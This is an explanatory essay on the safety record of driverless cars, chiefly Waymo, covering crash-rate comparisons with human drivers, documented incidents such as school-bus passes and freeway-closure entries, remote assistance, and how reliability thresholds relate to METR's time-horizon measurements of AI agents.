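The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco in January 2025 and involved a Waymo stopped at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Waymo reported the car's speed to NHTSA as zero. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, according to another report to NHTSA, and died after a second car struck him. A third death, in Dallas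 in August 2026, falls outside the data. A car hit a pedestrian and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

There were therefore at least two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, presumably two of Waymo's three serious crashes. They can't be compared directly with RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers all kinds of road. Waymo's data count its own vehicles in crashes on surface streets. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one to a count of deaths but two to a count of vehicles in fatal crashes.

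*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a comparable rate for human drivers. The IIHS is a research group funded by American car insurers. In Waymo's first four areas, the study counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so Waymo's record is encouraging but just short of the usual standard of proof. The comparison is also rough, because the IIHS data end in 2024 and leave out Atlanta.

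### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues dealt with the difference in reporting by reading the crash reports one by one. Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The team reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then removed 239 that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. They removed two more because their descriptions were too incomplete.

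For each of the remaining 736 crashes, three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. At least two of the researchers had to agree, and they discussed the crashes where no two did. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

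Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. The cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

The result depends on the judgement about which crashes people would report. If the team had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they marked "yes", the reduction would have been 88%. If they had counted all 372 driverless incidents, Waymo would have appeared to crash 83% more often than people. The federal records show police involvement in only 68% of the "yes" crashes and 42% of the "maybe" ones, which suggests that the team was generous in what it counted.

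Results by city vary more than the total suggests. The last column gives Waymo's own figures for injury crashes over a longer period.

| City | Driverless miles in the IIHS study | Crashes | Compared with people, IIHS | Injury crashes, Waymo through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
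| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 4% more | 84% fewer |

Waymo has had too few crashes in Austin to show whether it crashes more or less often than human drivers. It had two over a distance in which people would have had 1.9, so its true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than theirs to almost four times as high.

The gap in San Francisco comes largely from the choice of benchmark. IIHS compared Waymo with people driving throughout the urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city. The IIHS benchmark is 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo if the city's streets really are that much more dangerous than the rest of the region, but Waymo's 90% figure is too high if its weighting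 exaggerates the difference. Even against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's injury crashes in San Francisco were 76% less frequent.

### Why other fleets cannot be judged

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because American operators have to report crashes but not miles, and no other company publishes enough of its driverless mileage. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether 41 is high for the distance its cars drove.

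Jang tried to avoid this problem by comparing the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data and can include every operator. Crashes involving only one vehicle, and crashes where a car turned across another's path, made up a much smaller share for driverless cars than for people. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human-driven cars, the two are equally common. Leaving out the dominant operator barely changes that ratio but makes it very uncertain. The mix also doesn't measure how often crashes happen, since a fleet with twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

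Tesla's small robotaxi service in Austin reported two crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. The company redacts most of the important details from its reports, including what happened. For a small fleet, a period without injuries is weak evidence of safety. A fleet whose rate of injury crashes matched Waymo's human benchmark would still have about a 15% chance of injuring nobody in 500,000 miles.

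Over roughly the same period, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two, including some with a safety driver on board. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. Few other fleets have enough experience for a serious comparison, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about automated car crashes.

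Miles driven under supervision can't show how safe a car is by itself, because they measure the car and the driver together. Suppose a car would crash once every 50,000 miles by itself, and its driver prevents 95% of those crashes. Together they crash once every million miles, which looks excellent, although the car is far from ready to drive alone. Drivers also choose when to use such a system, and may use it mostly on easy roads. Supervision can also make a car look less safe than it is. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that watching a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

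### What the comparison leaves out

**Roads and weather.** Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is fair, but it provides no evidence about freeway driving, where mistakes happen at higher speed. Neither side's data include much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. These objections limit where the result applies, but they don't weaken it there. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon begin driverless operations in Denver, where snowy winters will test some of these objections.

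The totals combine every version of the software since the driverless service began. Waymo argues that smaller groups would be too small to analyse and that recent miles dominate the total. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Still, a dangerous update could go unnoticed in the average for some time. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for one million miles, it would on average add fewer than one crash to a total of 183.

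Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote human, so their crash record reflects both the software and that help. The distinction doesn't affect a pedestrian's safety, but it matters when judging the AI, because the crash data don't show how often the software would have failed without help.

Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody in them to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. This makes the injury figures a poorer guide to how well the car drives. But an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

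Empty driving also affects how exposure should be measured. People travel to get somewhere, so the relevant measure is arguably injuries per mile with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury rate per passenger-carrying mile would be 1.35 per million, 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't publish the share of its miles that are empty, and taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares.

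The human crash rates used as a benchmark for driverless fleets include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and people in old cars. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so a crash rate for them alone is hard to calculate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for human-driven vehicles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% less frequent than those for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% less frequent than those for the newest ones. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage, though the people driving the newer cars may still have been tired or drunk.

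### How much safer is safe enough?

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND argued that more people would die if automated cars were kept off the road until they were nearly perfect. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model adds up the deaths from human and automated driving each year, as more people switch to automated cars and the cars improve. They ran it for 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopt the cars. Over the long term, the 10% policy never led to more deaths than waiting did, and in some futures it saved more than half a million lives.

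The small initial improvement can't account for most of that benefit. At the 2025 US road death toll, cars that drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer would save about 370 lives a year, while cars 90% safer would save about 3,300. In the model, early release helps mainly if it brings the much safer cars sooner, or gets more people to use them by the time they arrive. That is plausible if developers can learn to handle rare situations only when cars meet them on real roads. It is less plausible if developers can learn as much from supervised driving and simulation, or if a few terrible crashes turn the public against the technology.

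A 10% standard would also be almost impossible to enforce before release. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that its death rate was 10% below the human rate.

On the streets where it operates, Waymo has already passed the 75% mark for injuries and probably the 90% mark for serious ones. The choice between releasing a barely better car and waiting for a nearly perfect one is therefore less pressing for Waymo than it looked in 2017, but it remains open for companies that don't publish their mileage.

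In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a better average safety record does not make a vehicle acceptably safe unless it also meets legal and ethical limits. One concern is that the car could shift risk from one group to another. For example, if human drivers in a city killed 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, an automated fleet that killed 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians over the same distance would halve total deaths. But it would put pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, in more danger.

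Waymo's data show no sign of such a shift. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The IIHS study found slightly more crashes with cyclists than human drivers have, but it counted only three, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many.

The other concern is negligence. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone is to blame even after 30 years of safe driving, and courts don't weigh the death against the crashes that person avoided. On this view, a company that knows its cars make a particular dangerous mistake has to fix it, even if the cars are already much safer than human drivers overall. Kalra and Groves' model leaves out this duty because it counts only total deaths. The two positions can be combined by letting a fleet operate once it is clearly safer than human drivers on average, while still requiring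 the company to stop or restrict it when a specific danger is found.

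## Incident reports: rare failures on the road and the people who cover for them

Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do, yet they have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Incident reports can often explain such mistakes in a way that crash rates can't, because investigators and companies reconstruct what the car detected, what it did and what engineers changed afterwards.

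The best-documented cases, described below, mostly involve ordinary things such as school buses, traffic cones, dead traffic lights and a woman pushing a bicycle. They mostly fit the view of Ed Olson, chief executive of May Mobility. He told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with odd objects, such as a disco ball that someone is carrying down the street, but that situations that require reasoning about human behaviour are harder.

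### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymos began to stop or slow down for these buses and then drive on too early. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a new software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. It had not caused this behaviour before the release, but with the new predictions it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make the car drive on to clear the path.

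Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. NHTSA had opened its own investigation after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

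The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In March 2026, Wired reported that a school district had tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

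Koopman speculates that such fixes fail because of end-to-end learning, in which developers train a system as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. If the system learns a bad habit, they may struggle to work out which new examples would remove it. The original fault, however, had a more ordinary cause. In at least one later violation, the car stopped correctly, but a remote helper then gave it wrong information. School bus violations that look the same from outside therefore have several causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

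### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the Bay Area incidents happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

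Waymo suspended freeway driving and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also let remote helpers do more to assist there. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". A spokesperson said the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

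Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept, because Waymo's next recall, of 4,488 vehicles, listed eleven closed-lane incidents in the 40 days up to 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and the company had already recalled its cars for the same kind of failure. Nobody was hurt in any of the eleven incidents. The cars will stay off freeways until Waymo has a better remedy.

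On the same day, Waymo issued a second recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules. Cones across an open lane and a stop arm on a bus also temporarily override what the road markings and signals would allow. Failures to follow these temporary instructions may come from a single weakness, in which case a general improvement would do more than a separate fix for each.

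### Dead traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymos stalled and held up traffic (Yoshida, *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*). The software was designed to treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo later gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation, and revised its emergency procedures.

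One dead traffic light is a minor problem for one car, but the power cut was a common-cause failure because it caused uncertainty in many cars at once and overloaded the people who were supposed to back them up. Koopman told Yoshida that even if 98% of cars handle an emergency correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble.

Koopman proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco before the next big earthquake. American airports already have to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, partly to expose wrong assumptions, such as an out-of-date hospital phone number. Unlike simulations of one car at a time, a rehearsal would test whether a company has enough helpers and whether police can move stalled cars.

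### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

The first pedestrian death involving an automated test car happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her at about 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019.

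The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore kept failing to predict that she would continue across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

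The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving. The last safeguard was the safety driver, who had been watching a video on a phone. Uber later removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and put a second person in its test cars.

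Each of these choices was understandable if another safeguard worked, but Herzberg died because the safeguards relied on one another. Uber could tolerate a delay in braking if the driver was alert, and a distracted driver was less dangerous if the car could brake for itself.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car made a collision worse by trying to pull over afterwards. A human driver had hit a woman who was crossing the street and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic usually makes sense after a side impact, so the car drove towards the kerb and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

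Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after a collision like this one. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because regulators said Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging. The company closed its robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

Few human drivers would pull over with someone under the car, because they would remember that a person had just been in front of them. For the software, this situation was rare even among crashes, which are themselves rare. Test scenarios that end at impact would not cover what happens afterward, and recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no examples of it.

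### Requiring less of the software

The simplest way to operate cars before their software can handle everything is to narrow the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a company allows its cars to drive. If half of a fleet's dangerous failures occur on 5% of its miles, avoiding those miles lowers its failure rate per mile by 47%, a gain of almost 0.3 nines with no improvement in the software.

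Waymo has done this for floods as well as for freeways. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to an impassable flooded stretch of 40-mile-per-hour road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. On faster roads, the software might slow the car for floodwater but not stop it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

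A restriction helps only if the company can predict where the danger will be. The San Francisco power cut was unplanned, and a burst water main can flood a permitted street in dry weather. Restrictions can also slow learning, because driverless cars that avoid freeways gain no experience of freeway closures. Waymo partly makes up for this by still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

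Unlike an airliner in mid-air, a car that is unsure what to do can also slow down and stop. Stopping turns a possible crash into a delay, and people can accept far more delays than deaths. But the safest place to stop depends on the situation. Cruise's car would have been safer staying in its lane than pulling over to the kerb, whereas a car stopped in a fast freeway lane is a hazard. During the power cut, hundreds of cautious stops blocked traffic.

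### Remote assistance

The third way to require less of the software is to let a person help when the car is unsure. Cruise and Waymo have both published some figures on this. In late 2023, Cruise said its cars asked for help every four to five miles and received it for 2% to 4% of their driving time. It had about one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures show that the cars relied on people far more often than their crash record would suggest. They aren't a failure rate, though, because many requests were precautionary and the car often resolved the problem before a helper did anything.

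In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each helper assists one car at a time, the average car can get help at most 2.3% of the time. That may be enough on a normal day. But suppose that in a power cut each car reaches a dead traffic light every two minutes and needs 30 seconds of a helper's time. The team could then keep only 280 cars moving, even if no other car in the country needed help. Koopman argues that companies should plan staffing for such surges.

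Koopman thinks robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without remote assistance. For that assistance to work, he says, the car has to recognise that it needs help, and the helper has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and make the right decision.

Overconfident software fails the first condition, because a car that does not recognise a construction zone will not request help with it. A helper might also need more than a live picture to understand the scene. For example, they might need to know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit.

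Koopman estimates that a remote helper may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost 1,000 feet in ten seconds, so a helper can rarely prevent a mistake at freeway speed unless the car slows down first. Waymo's decision to slow its cars in suspected construction zones is therefore useful even when the software is wrong about what to do next. Cruise's car dragged the woman for only a few seconds, too briefly for a remote helper to intervene.

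In a case in Austin, the remote helper was wrong. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo then drove past while children were boarding.

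Waymo says that its helpers advise the car and do not drive it, and that an outside auditor has reviewed the programme. The industry's standard definition, which the NTSB also uses, likewise describes remote assistance as information or advice. Koopman rejects the comparison with phoning a friend, because the car may be unable to tell when the advice is wrong. The Austin case supports him, because the helper's wrong answer led a correctly stopped car to break the law, even though the helper never touched the controls. An audit can establish that helpers are suitably trained and supervised, but the public would also need to know how often they answer wrongly.

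The arithmetic is the same as for software that refers difficult cases to a doctor. Suppose a car meets one situation it would mishandle every 1,000 miles, recognises 99% of these situations, and gets the right answer from a helper 99% of the time when it asks. It would then make a mistake about once every 50,000 miles, a gain of 1.7 nines. If it recognised 99.9% of these situations, it would still make a mistake about once every 91,000 miles, because most of the remaining mistakes would come from the helpers.

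Unnecessary questions also carry a risk. If the car asks once every 100 miles about something it would have handled correctly, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong and the car follows it, those questions alone cause one mistake every 100,000 miles. The car could reduce this risk by double-checking some answers. For example, when its own cameras show flashing red lights, it could wait for a second helper to agree before passing a bus.

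Koopman's claim that every robotaxi incident in the news comes from a failure of one of his four conditions is too broad. A helper can't prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind at a red light, and any confident software mistake counts as a failure to ask for help. The conditions are more useful for finding weak points in a particular system than for explaining every incident.

### Incidents without a denominator

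Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often cars handled the same situation correctly, which a count of incidents leaves out. If Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses in Austin in the period when they passed 24, they would have been right 97.6% of the time, or 1.6 nines per bus. If they had met 10,000, they would have been right 99.76% of the time, or 2.6 nines. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing includes neither that rate nor Waymo's own. Five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo was still stopped and the helper had not yet answered.

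The number of recorded violations also depends on whether school buses have cameras. The bus in that incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district without them would probably record fewer violations even if the cars drove no better.

NHTSA's finding that most of the school-bus incidents came after the fix has a similar weakness. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while its replacement had been on the road for almost a year when the new inquiry opened. With invented figures of ten incidents a month for two months before the fix and three a month for eight school months after it, the totals would be 20 before and 24 after. Most incidents would have come after the fix even though it cut the monthly rate by 70%. The real numbers may be better or worse, but NHTSA hid the total in its public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most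 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Incidents also come in clusters. The 13 freeway entries that Waymo described in its June recall happened on only three days, probably because several cars met the same closure and made the same mistake. They are closer to three observations than to 13 for estimating how often the software fails at a new closure. A count of 13 independent events typically varies by about 28%, and a count of three by about 58%.

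After its crash, Cruise told NHTSA that, without the software change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a reliability of seven to eight nines per mile. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the time of the crash. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so this one crash neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

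On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The collision does not by itself show that the software failed. To judge that, investigators have to determine how fast the car was going, when its sensors could first have detected the child, and whether a careful driver would already have slowed down for the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

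## How reliability thresholds lengthen the time AI takes to cross the human range

Suppose a developer halves a system's failure rate every year, starting from a system that fails half the time. The system reaches 99% success in 5.6 years. Reaching 99.999999% takes another 20 years at the same pace. Progress seems to stop because the success rate rises by 49 percentage points in the first 5.6 years and by less than one in the next 20.

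If the failure rate halves every *h* years, going from a failure rate of *f*₀ to a lower rate *f*₁ takes

*h* × log₂(*f*₀/*f*₁) years.

Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings (log₂(10) ≈ 3.3). The table gives the number of years it takes to get from 50% success to several reliability thresholds.

| Failure rate halves every | 99% | 99.9% | Four nines | Six nines | Eight nines |
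|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 18.9 | 25.6 |
| 2 years | 11.3 | 17.9 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 51.2 |

A system that halves its failure rate every three months can still take longer to become useful than one that halves it every year, if the faster one has to be more reliable. If both start out failing half the time, the faster one takes 6.4 years to reach 99.999999% reliability, while the slower one takes 5.6 years to reach 99%. A head start helps much less than a faster pace, because starting with a failure rate of a quarter instead of half saves only one halving.

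A steady halving time is an optimistic assumption if rare situations follow a power law. At *a* = 1, where each nine takes 100 times as much data, a developer has to quadruple its total data every year to halve the failure rate every year. Waymo's driverless mileage has grown about that fast, from 7.1 million miles in October 2023 to 271.3 million in June 2026. Six more years at that rate would take the total past a trillion miles, about a third of what all Americans drive in a year. After that, halvings would have to come mostly from simulation, better generalisation or better use of each mile.

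### Which humans count

Traversal time, the time AI takes to go from the bottom to the top of the human range, depends on where the range starts. On an office task where the weakest trained worker fails half the time and the best fails once in 100 attempts, an AI that halves its failures every year crosses the range in 5.6 years.

Licensed drivers may cover a narrower range. If the most dangerous are 30 times as likely to crash as the safest, the same AI takes 4.9 years to cross that range. Most of the wait comes before that, while the AI is worse than any licensed driver. The range is much wider if it includes learners. A beginner who would crash every ten miles without an instructor is about 16 halvings behind an ordinary driver, who has a reported crash about once in 500,000 miles. People close that gap in less than a hundred hours of practice, and society doesn't let them drive alone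 until they have. AI therefore seems to have been slow to cross the human range in driving partly because nobody sees the lower part of that range in traffic.

### Time per nine on the road

California requires companies that test automated cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, in which the driver takes over or the software gives up control. Waymo reported about one disengagement per 1,200 miles in 2015, when it was still Google's project, and about one per 30,000 miles in 2020. The rate halved roughly every 13 months, an improvement of 1.4 nines in five years. In 2021 it worsened to about one per 8,000 miles. Waymo was expanding its tests in San Francisco that year, so harder streets are a more likely explanation than worse software.

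Companies have discretion over which takeovers they report, and they choose the test roads. A nervous safety driver takes over more often, which makes the software look worse, and most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. The takeover data also stop covering the best software once it runs in cars with no driver to take over.

Tesla owners log their drives and critical interventions on public trackers. Unlike company tests, these records cover ordinary customers on ordinary roads. But owners decide which interventions are critical, the keenest owners tend to get new versions first, and each version may collect few miles before the next one replaces it. If a version has 20 critical interventions, chance alone moves its rate by about 22%. A shift towards motorway driving could easily double the apparent distance between interventions.

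Crash rates measure harm directly, but other road users will cause some crashes however well the AI drives. Taken at face value, the slow change in Waymo's injury crash rate relative to human drivers implies that each additional nine of reliability takes nearly 60 years.

| Record | Change | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, as Karpathy remembers it | Two or three nines in five years | 1.7 to 2.5 |
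| Waymo's California disengagements, 2015 to 2020 | One per 1,200 miles to one per 30,000 | 3.6 |
| Waymo's injury crashes relative to people, 2023 to 2026 | 80% fewer to 82% fewer | Nearly 60 |
| Deaths per mile in all American driving, 1994 to 2013 | 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million | 95 |

The first two rows roughly fit a halving time of six months to a year, but neither counts crashes, and neither continues far enough to show whether the fourth or fifth nine takes as long as the second. Nobody has measured how long each additional nine takes at the reliability levels that matter most.

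### Dates of unsupervised use

The year a machine first works alone, which forecasters often use as a sign of how good it is, also depends on the reliability threshold it must meet. In 2018, American regulators let software with 87% sensitivity screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician. Chest X-ray software has since caught 99% of abnormal X-rays in a Danish study, but in Britain a person must still sign every report.

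A system can also lose permission to operate without becoming less capable. Waymo's cars drove themselves on California freeways in October 2026 but had stopped by the end of November, because regulators lost confidence in how the cars handled closed lanes. The threshold may also be commercial. Karpathy thinks Waymo has deployed few cars mainly because they do not yet pay for themselves, and cheaper sensors could change that without making the driving more reliable.

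### How METR measures agents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the longest data series on the progress of language-model agents. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

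Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays experienced professionals to do many of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the rest. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer, with one number for the 50% horizon, *h*, and another, *β*, for how steeply success falls. The horizon at any success rate *p* is then

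*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These rates look fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

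Claude Opus 4.6 led this measure in March 2026 with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR (2026) put its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon, which is wide because the suite contained few tasks that the model could not do. METR added more models in April and May but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

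A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the team added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

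### A half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to estimate the horizons for other success rates from the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, since it has to get through both days.

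In general, the success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), and the horizon at success rate *p* is

*h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5).

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon is 1/69. Each further nine divides the horizon by ten. For a task of fixed length, doubling *h* halves the failure rate once failures are rare. Ord's model is then equivalent to the halving model, with METR's doubling time as the halving time.

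An agent's horizon has to double 6.1 times before the agent succeeds 99% of the time at tasks it now completes half the time, and 3.3 more times for each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%). If the horizon doubles every seven months, reaching 99% takes three and a half years and each further nine takes 23 months. If it doubles every four months, reaching 99% takes two years and each further nine takes 13 months.

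Ord suggested that the model might hold because errors compound over the many steps of a long task and agents are poor at recovering from them. If agents became good at recovering, their reliability on long tasks could rise much faster than the model implies.

### Testing the model against the 80% horizons

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can check, namely that the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon for every agent.

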